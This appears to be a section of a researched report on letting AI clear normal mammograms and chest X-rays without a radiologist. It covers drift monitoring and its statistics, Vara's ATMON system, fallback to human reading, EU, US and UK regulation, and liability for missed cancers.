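The AI's own software can also change. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The table covers the mammograms that scored 1 to 7, the range AITIC planned to clear.

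| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms scoring 1 to 7 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers among them | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers among them | 61 | 67 |

A department that tracked only the share of scans cleared would not have noticed that this update improved the sorting, and it would also have missed an equally large decline. Although the newer version did better on average, eleven screen-detected cancers no longer received the top score, including three that both radiologists had rated at least moderately suspicious.

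### Signals and when they arrive

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of AI scores | Same day | A new scanner, image setting or software version | A loss of accuracy that leaves the overall pattern of scores unchanged |
| Share of scans cleared | Within a week | An operating point that no longer fits | Worse sorting at the same share |
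| Recall rate | Within weeks | A change in patients or readers | Disease on scans that nobody read |
| Radiologists' reading of a random sample of cleared scans | Within days | Visible disease that the AI cleared | Faint disease, and rare misses outside the sample |
| Interval cancers | After two or three years | Cancers that screening missed | Any problem that began recently |

Score distributions are useful because they can be compared without knowing which women have cancer. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses them to correct an AI's scores as well as to detect a problem. The method replaces each new score with the score at the same percentile in an earlier reference set, so a mammogram at the 90th percentile on the new scanner gets the score that marked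 the 90th percentile on the old one. Mammograms from about 250 women were enough to make the adjustment.

On one unfamiliar scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1) rose from 0.30 to 0.65. On two others it stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64, because the method mainly restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. The researchers simulated the changes over time instead of observing them in a clinic, and several of them worked for Kheiron, a mammography AI company.

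The correction also assumes that the patients have not changed. If a programme starts inviting older women, who are more likely to have cancer, the scores should rise. Forcing them back to the old pattern would push some cancers below the threshold, so somebody has to find out why the scores changed before adjusting them. *RAISE* (2023), which covers managing radiology AI throughout its use, proposes that AI teams reset thresholds periodically in consultation with medical leaders. At that time, regulations in some places ruled out fully automatic resetting.

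DeepHealth found that the share of mammograms its own software flagged as suspicious hardly changed over a year of use, and concluded that there was no significant drift. The stable share is some evidence that the scanners and thresholds were stable, but the Norwegian comparison shows that accuracy can change a good deal while the share stays the same.

Performance measures also fluctuate for reasons other than drift. In Kelly and colleagues' shadow test, recall and cancer detection varied so much from week to week, for both human readers and the AI, that the researchers considered drift hard to detect. They ran the AI for about eight weeks and wanted longer studies to confirm that its performance was stable.

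### Why a doubling of missed cancers is hard to see

In an invented example, a site clears 10,000 mammograms a year and expects 3.5 missed cancers among them, the same rate as in the earlier example with 60,000 cleared scans. Suppose it eventually learns about every one. If the average number is $\lambda$ and the cancers occur independently, the chance of 8 or more in a year is

$$P(X\ge 8)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{7}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

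With $\lambda=3.5$, this chance is about 3%, so an alarm set at 8 rarely goes off by mistake. But if the miss rate doubles and $\lambda$ rises to 7, the chance is still only 40%, so the site would probably have no alarm that year even though the AI was missing twice as many cancers as expected. Lowering the alarm to 6 would catch 70% of doublings but would also cause a false alarm about one year in seven.

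The rate of 3.5 is plausible. Radiologists had found 4.0 cancers per 10,000 among the Norwegian mammograms that the older Transpara version scored 1 to 7, and 1.2 per 10,000 among those the newer version scored 1 to 7. Including interval cancers raises these rates to 11.6 and 9.6. The higher rates give a stronger signal, but many of the interval cancers are weak evidence about the AI because radiologists had missed them too.

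Combining ten such sites helps a great deal if they all have the same problem, and very little if only one does.

| What happens | Expected misses a year | Alarm set at | False alarms | Chance of catching it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site on its own, miss rate doubles | 3.5 rises to 7 | 8 | 3% of years | 40% |
| Ten sites combined, rate doubles at all of them | 35 rises to 70 | 47 | 3% of years | Over 99% |
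| Ten sites combined, rate doubles at one | 35 rises to 38.5 | 47 | 3% of years | 10% |

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) found a similar weakness in central monitoring. In a simulated network of hospitals, monitoring each site separately detected drift better than pooling all the AI's outputs, improving a score that combines missed drifts and false alarms by 1.4% to 10.3%. That AI predicted response to cancer treatment, so the gain may differ in screening. False alarms also add up across separately monitored sites. If ten sites each had a 3% yearly false-alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm in about a quarter of years.

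The best compromise is probably to monitor signals that arrive quickly, such as scores, at each site and to pool rare ones, such as missed cancers, across sites with the same machine model and software version. Those sites are the most likely to fail at the same time.

Pooling of this kind needs a shared registry, run by a professional body or a national screening programme. For each scan, it would need to record the AI version, threshold and score, the imaging machine and its software, and what later happened to the patient. Kelly and colleagues call for independent platforms to monitor performance in real time, and for central oversight of whether the AI works equally well for different groups of women. Two months of data from two services were too little to judge that.

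The UK already has part of the structure needed for monitoring. Medical physics departments regularly test mammography machines under a national protocol, usually by imaging a plastic test object. Mackenzie and colleagues report that these departments do little routine testing of image processing, the source of the trouble in the Scottish study. They suggest training AI on unprocessed images, which upgrades alter less, but hospitals rarely store these images.

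Radiologists could detect a problem sooner by reading a random sample of the mammograms the AI has cleared. If they read 1,000 out of 10,000, they should find, on average, one cancer in every three such samples, which is too few to track. They could instead count the scans they would have sent for further tests. If that is normally 10 in 1,000, an alarm set at 17 would go off falsely about 3% of the time and catch a doubling 78% of the time, within days of the reading. Most of the women whose scans they flagged would turn out not to have cancer, so a rise would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the AI is missing more disease.

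### ATMON and Gefter's objection

When Vara announced its certificate for autonomous triage in September 2026, it gave much of the credit to its Autonomous-Triage Monitoring system (ATMON). According to Vara, ATMON sets an operating point for each site and tracks mammography hardware, the condition of the system and daily performance signals. If these move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. In a longer post, Vara also lists cancer detection and recall rates among the signals, and says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019.

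Neither announcement gives the limits, how far outside them a signal must go, or how often ATMON would have stopped a site in the past. No independent test of ATMON has been found. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) describes the system as a way to ensure the AI is always accurate, but the article relies on the company's statements, and monitoring can only detect errors after the AI has started making them.

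PRAIM, Vara's main study, doesn't fill the gap because it tested a different way of using the AI, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. It involved no clearing, so it could not test a return to human reading. An earlier conference abstract by Byng, Bunk and colleagues, most of whom worked for Vara, recommends continuous live monitoring. However, its results show how uncertain such data can be. The odds of finding a cancer were 11% higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 6% lower to 31% higher.

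Carey reports that Warren Gefter, speaking in the RSNA debate on chest X-rays nine months before Vara's announcement, said that autonomous AI needs reliable real-time drift detection and that this does "not exist currently".

Gefter's objection seems right about missed disease but too strong about changes in equipment. The site in the example screens about 320 women a week. If it clears 60% of their mammograms on average, chance alone would usually keep the weekly share between 55% and 65%. Software could detect a fall to 45% within days and a new scanner immediately.

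Missed cancers have no such signal, because nobody knows that week which of the cleared women have cancer. The cancer detection rate is a poor substitute. At 7 cancers per 1,000 women, the site would have about 117 cancers a year. If the AI's misses doubled, radiologists would find three or four fewer cancers a year, but chance alone could change the total by about 20 in either direction.

ATMON could therefore work exactly as Vara describes and still not detect a doubling of missed cancers at one site. Vara could settle part of the argument by running ATMON on its records since 2019 and publishing how quickly it detects known scanner changes and how many false alarms it produces. Missed findings are harder to detect on chest X-rays, which have no equivalent of interval cancers. Saurabh Jha, Gefter's opponent in the debate, said radiologists' role would become quality control. For films the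 AI has cleared, quality control would have to include radiologists regularly reading a sample.

### Going back to human reading

A site can go back to human reading only if it has radiologists to do it. If AI has been clearing 60% of the mammograms, stopping it multiplies the reading workload by two and a half. One site could probably cope. In the example, it would have about 190 extra mammograms a week, each read by two radiologists. At PRAIM's median of 30 seconds for an untagged mammogram, that is a little over three hours of work in total.

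A faulty update could force many sites to stop using the AI on the same day. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If every site using it adopted autonomous triage and cleared the same share of mammograms that PRAIM's software tagged as normal (56.7%), stopping would add roughly 2,400 hours of reading a month. Some of that work would fall on departments that had cut posts or whose radiologists were out of practice. A national programme should therefore plan enough reserve reading capacity for many sites losing the AI at once, perhaps by letting unaffected regions read for the others.

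When reading returns to radiologists, the scans also have to reach them. Eight of the nine UK screening services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed used paper to show which reading step came next, so if the AI software automatically switched scans back to human reading, radiologists might not receive them. Programmes already need a way to send mammograms that the AI cannot process to a second human reader, and they could use it for these scans too.

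The rule for stopping should depend on the signal. If a site starts using a new machine or software version, the AI should stop clearing mammograms at once, without waiting for a statistical test. The image file normally records the version, although Mackenzie and colleagues warn that these records can be incomplete or wrong. The site could then check the scores on a few hundred new mammograms, which would take about a week in the example. If the cleared share jumps, the site should investigate the same day. A rise in interval cancers is more ambiguous, so experts should reread the original mammograms. Departments should write these rules down in advance and name the person who can restart the AI, because a department with a backlog has a strong reason to explain an alarm away.

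Restarting usually means choosing a new baseline. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) proposes that, after an audit and any repairs, the site build a new reference set from the audited period and measure later changes against it. This keeps the alarm from continuing to go off after a harmless scanner upgrade. But if performance was slightly worse in the audited period, each reset makes that worse performance the new baseline, so the site should also keep comparing its performance with the original baseline.

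Stopping the AI does not help people whose scans it has already cleared. If a site discovers that a scanner update six weeks earlier had lowered the AI's scores, it has about 1,150 cleared mammograms to reconsider. One radiologist could read them in about 10 hours. Even at double the normal miss rate, they would contain only about one cancer on average, but a larger fall in scores could leave many more. The site could also apply a corrected threshold and start with the mammograms the AI would no longer clear, but only if it has stored each scan's score, threshold and software version.

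Gradual drift has no obvious starting date, so radiologists could reread the cleared scans in batches, working backwards until the share they would have sent for further tests returned to its usual level. If the drift were discovered through interval cancers two years later, many of the women would be due for another mammogram or would already have had one. Bringing the next screen forward might help them more than rereading the old images. A patient whose pneumothorax was missed on a chest X-ray may need treatment the same day, so rereading should begin with the most recent films.

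## Authorisation and legal responsibility

Letting AI clear scans raises three separate legal questions. Regulators and certification bodies decide whether a company may sell the software for that use. Screening rules, radiation law and medical law determine whether a clinic may leave a scan unread by a person, and they can prevent a clinic from using the software this way even if it is authorised for sale. If the AI misses a cancer, a court or an insurer may have to decide who compensates the patient.

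### Permission to sell in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), covers selling medical devices and putting them into service. A manufacturer states the product's intended purpose and collects evidence that it works safely for that purpose. For all but the lowest-risk software, a notified body, which is an independent certification organisation designated by a national authority, then checks the evidence and issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then add the CE mark and sell the product throughout the EU.

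The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Diagnostic software is normally Class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Vara's certificate for clearing mammograms is Class IIb. A missed cancer could arguably meet the criterion for either IIb or III, and Vara's announcement does not explain the choice. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so the choice affects what outsiders can check.

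A department also can't tell much from the class about how independently the software works. Grand Challenge, an online catalogue of medical imaging AI, lists an earlier Vara product as Class IIb too, although its certified purpose was only to "aid" the assessment of breast images. A department therefore needs to read the intended purpose, since the CE mark and the class look the same for both uses.

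### Vara's certificate and ChestLink's

Vara announced its new certificate on 2 September 2026. If the software classes a screening mammogram as clearly normal, the certificate allows it to report the mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read every other mammogram. As Constantin explains, the permission covers only organised population screening, so a clinic could not use it for a woman who has found a lump.

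Vara calls this the first breast AI certified anywhere to work this way. The company had first obtained narrower permissions. Vara (2026) lists a certificate obtained within the previous year for use as an independent second reader, and announces another for reading tomosynthesis, dated 10 June 2026. The September announcement mentions certification for both ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis but does not say whether clearing is allowed for both.

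The phrase "at least one radiologist" would also fit a programme that cleared the normal mammograms and dropped the second reader for the rest. PRAIM, which Vara funded and cites as an important part of its evidence, tested neither change. The notified body may have seen other data, but Vara has not published a trial of the arrangement it can now sell.

Vara writes in its longer post that screening programmes will not adopt clearing "tomorrow, and they are not meant to". It argues that guideline committees previously had no certified product to consider, and that the certificate will make prospective research easier. These are reasonable grounds for certifying a product before programmes are ready to use it, provided the programmes treat the certificate as permission to begin testing.

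Oxipit received a certificate for autonomous reporting in radiology before Vara did. Its Class IIb certificate, granted in 2022, allowed ChestLink to report chest X-rays without abnormalities on its own. Oxipit described a gradual introduction at each hospital, in which ChestLink was first tested on past X-rays, then reported with people checking its work, and finally reported autonomously. This sequence resembles staged delegation. However, the certificate came before the 2023 Danish study in which one in 13 of the films ChestLink cleared was abnormal, so certification evidently did not settle whether it was suitable for hospitals with many sick patients.

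### What a certificate leaves to national law

The MDR limits what a certificate can do. Its first article, which the compliance company Advisera reproduces, does not affect national law on the organisation and delivery of health care. Countries can still restrict a type of device for reasons that the MDR doesn't cover. The EU's radiation-protection directive, 2013/59/Euratom, also continues to apply.

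That directive places each medical exposure under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, who must be a doctor, dentist or other entitled health professional. Clinical responsibility includes evaluating the outcome of the exposure. A country could interpret this as requiring a person to look at every X-ray, or as allowing a practitioner to take responsibility for a system that clears some of them. A CE certificate does not settle which interpretation applies, because software can be safe enough to sell in a country that still requires a doctor to read each image.

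Germany, Vara's home market, shows how much this matters. BfS, the federal radiation-protection office, lists three sets of rules for the mammography programme:

- an ordinance that permits X-rays for the early detection of breast cancer
- the cancer-screening directive of the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what statutory health insurance covers
- an annex to the national contract between doctors and health insurers

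According to the medical news site DocCheck, two independent doctors must still read each mammogram. A German screening unit therefore couldn't use Vara's software to clear mammograms in routine care, even though the company says that more than half of the country's programme already runs on its products. (Its longer post gives the share as more than 60%.)

Changing the number of readers would also raise questions about data. From January 2027, amendments in G-BA's *Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie* (2026, version in force since 12 March) will give women a right to object to data processing in mammography screening. If many women objected, a programme might find it harder to link cleared mammograms to later cancers.

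### The AI Act's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI counts as high-risk if it is itself a medical device and must be assessed by a notified body. That includes most diagnostic imaging software. The Act no longer treats a component as high-risk merely because it automates a task inside a regulated product, but this exception would not apply to Vara, whose software is itself the medical device.

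Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by EU safety laws such as the MDR, including radiology AI. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, had campaigned unsuccessfully for medical devices to follow only the device rules.

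The Act will apply to products sold before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The version of Vara's software now on sale could therefore remain exempt from the high-risk duties for some time. MedTech Dive reports that Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, helped the company meet the Act's oversight requirement, but that requirement does not apply to anyone yet.

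Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the duty in full. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks and its level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
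- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation"
- stop it safely

The best argument that clearing can meet this duty is in the same article, which requires at least two people to separately verify each match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have required a human check of every result from medical devices too, but they did not. Vara describes the duty as keeping a human "on the loop", meaning that someone supervises the system without approving each decision. Article 14 doesn't use that phrase, but its wording allows this.

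The requirement that a person be able to reverse an output is harder to meet, because nobody can reverse a wrong "normal" on a mammogram that nobody has opened. A regulator could accept broader control, in which a named doctor can exclude certain women from clearing by the AI, order a human reading of any scan, or stop the AI at a site. Under a stricter interpretation, a person would need a chance to review each result before it took effect.

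ATMON alone probably does not meet the duty under either interpretation, because the duty requires a person to oversee the software, and ATMON is itself software that switches off other software. It could help people meet the duty if someone at each site understood its warnings and had the authority to act on them. Having radiologists also read a random sample of the cleared mammograms would make the case for compliance much stronger. Nobody can enforce the duty against these products before August 2028.

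The wording might change first. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit certain duties, including human oversight, where the MDR gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The MDR has detailed rules on risk and usability but no equivalent article on human oversight, so it would be difficult to show that it gives equal protection for this duty. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

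### What the FDA authorises

In the US, the FDA places imaging AI in categories according to its output.

| Category | What the software does | What the physician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Flags a scan or moves it up the worklist | Reads every scan, flagged or not |
| Detection | Marks a suspicious area | Searches the whole image and judges the mark |
| Diagnosis | Estimates how likely a lesion is to be disease, or describes its type | Makes the diagnosis |
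| Detection and diagnosis | Finds a lesion and assesses it | Reads the scan and makes the diagnosis |

"Triage" has a narrower meaning here than in Vara's "autonomous triage". AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* describes cmTriage, which lets radiologists sort their mammography worklist or send suspicious cases to the most senior readers. The mammograms it doesn't flag stay in the queue. A hospital that used such a product to clear unflagged mammograms would be using it for a purpose the FDA had not reviewed.

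The number of authorised products does not measure autonomy. The radiologist Pouyan Golshani counted 1,430 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices up to December 2025, according to a summary by GigHz (2026), a company he founded. The FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of them, or 76.5%. Golshani attributes radiology's large share partly to its digital images and common file standards, and warns that it does not mean a radiologist's job is close to being automated.

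No radiology product is known to have FDA authorisation to issue a report without a physician. The nearest precedent is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no eye specialist has to interpret. Most radiology AI reaches the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. A company that wanted its AI to issue X-ray reports without a physician would have trouble finding an equivalent device, so it would probably have to use the FDA's route for new types of device, as IDx-DR did.

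Breakthrough Device Designation has drawn attention to draft-report software. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority in review. The FDA grants it to devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, before the company has proved that they do. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced a designation for First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports. According to a footnote in the announcement, First Read is for investigational use only and the FDA has not cleared or approved it.

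Aidoc describes First Read as a broad chest X-ray system, but the FDA granted the designation for only four life-threatening findings. Aidoc also says that First Read shares its underlying architecture with an FDA-cleared abdominal CT triage product. That clearance covers a different task on a different kind of scan, so it is little evidence that First Read's draft reports are accurate. Even if the FDA authorises First Read, a clinician would still give final approval to each report under Aidoc's plan.

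### Who must read a mammogram in the United States

Neither FDA authorisation nor good performance would be enough for a hospital to let AI interpret mammograms alone. The Mammography Quality Standards Act, a federal law, requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms and the report to name that physician. This requirement is part of the regulatory challenge that Mitchell Katz mentioned in New York. DenseBreast-info, a breast-screening education site, gives legal and ethical reasons, as well as patients' preferences, for having a radiologist make the final interpretation.

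The regulations under that Act would also need adjusting if Congress ever allowed clearing. They require physicians to interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified. A radiologist who now reads 2,000 in that time would read only 800 if AI cleared 60% of them, so radiologists at small centres could lose their qualification.

No equivalent federal law covers chest X-rays. State rules on medical practice and insurers' payment rules are still generally written on the assumption that a physician interprets the image. A hospital would need to check both before relying on an AI report.

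### United Kingdom

Great Britain accepts many CE-marked devices, so the main obstacle there is to using the software rather than selling it. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer, usually an NHS trust or private provider, to ensure that someone evaluates the outcome of each medical exposure and records the evaluation. This evaluation is one of the practical tasks carried out by operators, whom the regulations define as people with adequate training whom the employer has entitled to do such tasks. On an ordinary reading, software cannot be an operator, and an AI report that no trained person has considered does not meet the requirement.

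Someone other than a radiologist can do the evaluation. Reporting radiographers do it for many X-rays, and some hospitals leave certain films to the doctor who requested them. A trust could therefore let AI issue the report on a normal chest X-ray and make the requesting doctor responsible for the evaluation. This would save radiologists' time, but the requesting doctor may be worse at evaluating the X-ray. In 2017, inspectors found that a hospital in Portsmouth had relied on junior doctors without suitable training to interpret chest X-rays, and some patients with lung cancer came to harm.

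The UK NSC is a further safeguard in breast screening. Its 2021 evidence review found the research too weak to support using AI, and there appears to be no later recommendation in favour of clearing. The EDITH trial should provide better evidence, but a good result for AI as a second reader would not answer the legal question about clearing, because a human operator would still have evaluated every mammogram.

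### Who answers for a missed cancer

Most research on liability concerns radiologists who read a scan with AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors in an invented case in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share was about 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when AI had missed it too. The pattern was similar in a version of the case where the radiologist had missed a lung cancer.

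These jurors therefore judged radiologists more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for missing the bleed unaided, and agreeing with a wrong AI did little to protect the radiologist. Jurors generally assigned less blame when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. The cases were short and written, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury discussion, so the percentages are weak evidence about real verdicts. But they support the fear some radiologists expressed in the aneurysm experiment, that they would have to follow up AI findings they doubted.

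That fear could lead to more unnecessary tests. Schiaffino and colleagues advise that radiologists need not explain why they overrule AI, which makes sense while AI produces many false alarms. But a radiologist worried about a lawsuit might still write a sentence about why the marked area looks harmless, and doing so for dozens of false marks would use up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

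When AI clears a scan, there is no radiologist's reading for a court to criticise. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft rule, under which the radiologist remains responsible for the interpretation, does not fit a scan that no radiologist interpreted. A patient could instead make a claim against any of these:

| Possible defendant | Likely claim | Main difficulty for the patient |
|---|---|---|
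| Hospital or screening programme | It used AI outside its certified purpose, chose a poor threshold or ignored a warning | A careful programme will still miss some cancers |
| Maker | The software was defective, or the instructions hid a known weakness | One missed cancer does not prove a defect |
| Supervising doctor | The doctor approved an unsafe system or failed to stop it | The doctor may have had no role in the patient's own scan |

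The patient is likely to sue the hospital first, because it owes the patient a duty of care and chose not to have a human read the scan. The patient's case would be much simpler if the hospital had broken a national rule requiring a human reading. If the hospital followed the rules, the case would depend on how well it had tested and monitored the AI.

Claims against makers are about to become easier in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to show that a defect harmed them but won't have to prove the maker was careless, and courts can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The version of Vara's software that went on sale in September may still fall under the older rules, under which lawyers have disputed whether software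 counts as a product.

The American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance. That would give developers a financial reason to set a cautious threshold, but hospitals often control the scanners and choose the patients, so they should keep some of the responsibility. Vara does not explain in either of its September posts who would compensate a patient whose cancer was missed on a cleared mammogram.

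Patients would also have to show that a human reading would have made a difference. In the Norwegian data, radiologists had found only 26 of the 135 cancers with scores of 1 to 7 at screening, so only about one in five of these women could point to a radiologist who had detected her cancer. Some of the others might find an expert willing to say that the cancer was visible, but that expert would already know the diagnosis when looking at the image.

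The records needed to settle such a case could be deleted before anyone brings it. The AI Act will require makers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but an interval cancer can appear two or three years after the mammogram. A hospital should agree in its contract to keep each scan's score, threshold and software version for at least as long as patients have to bring a claim.
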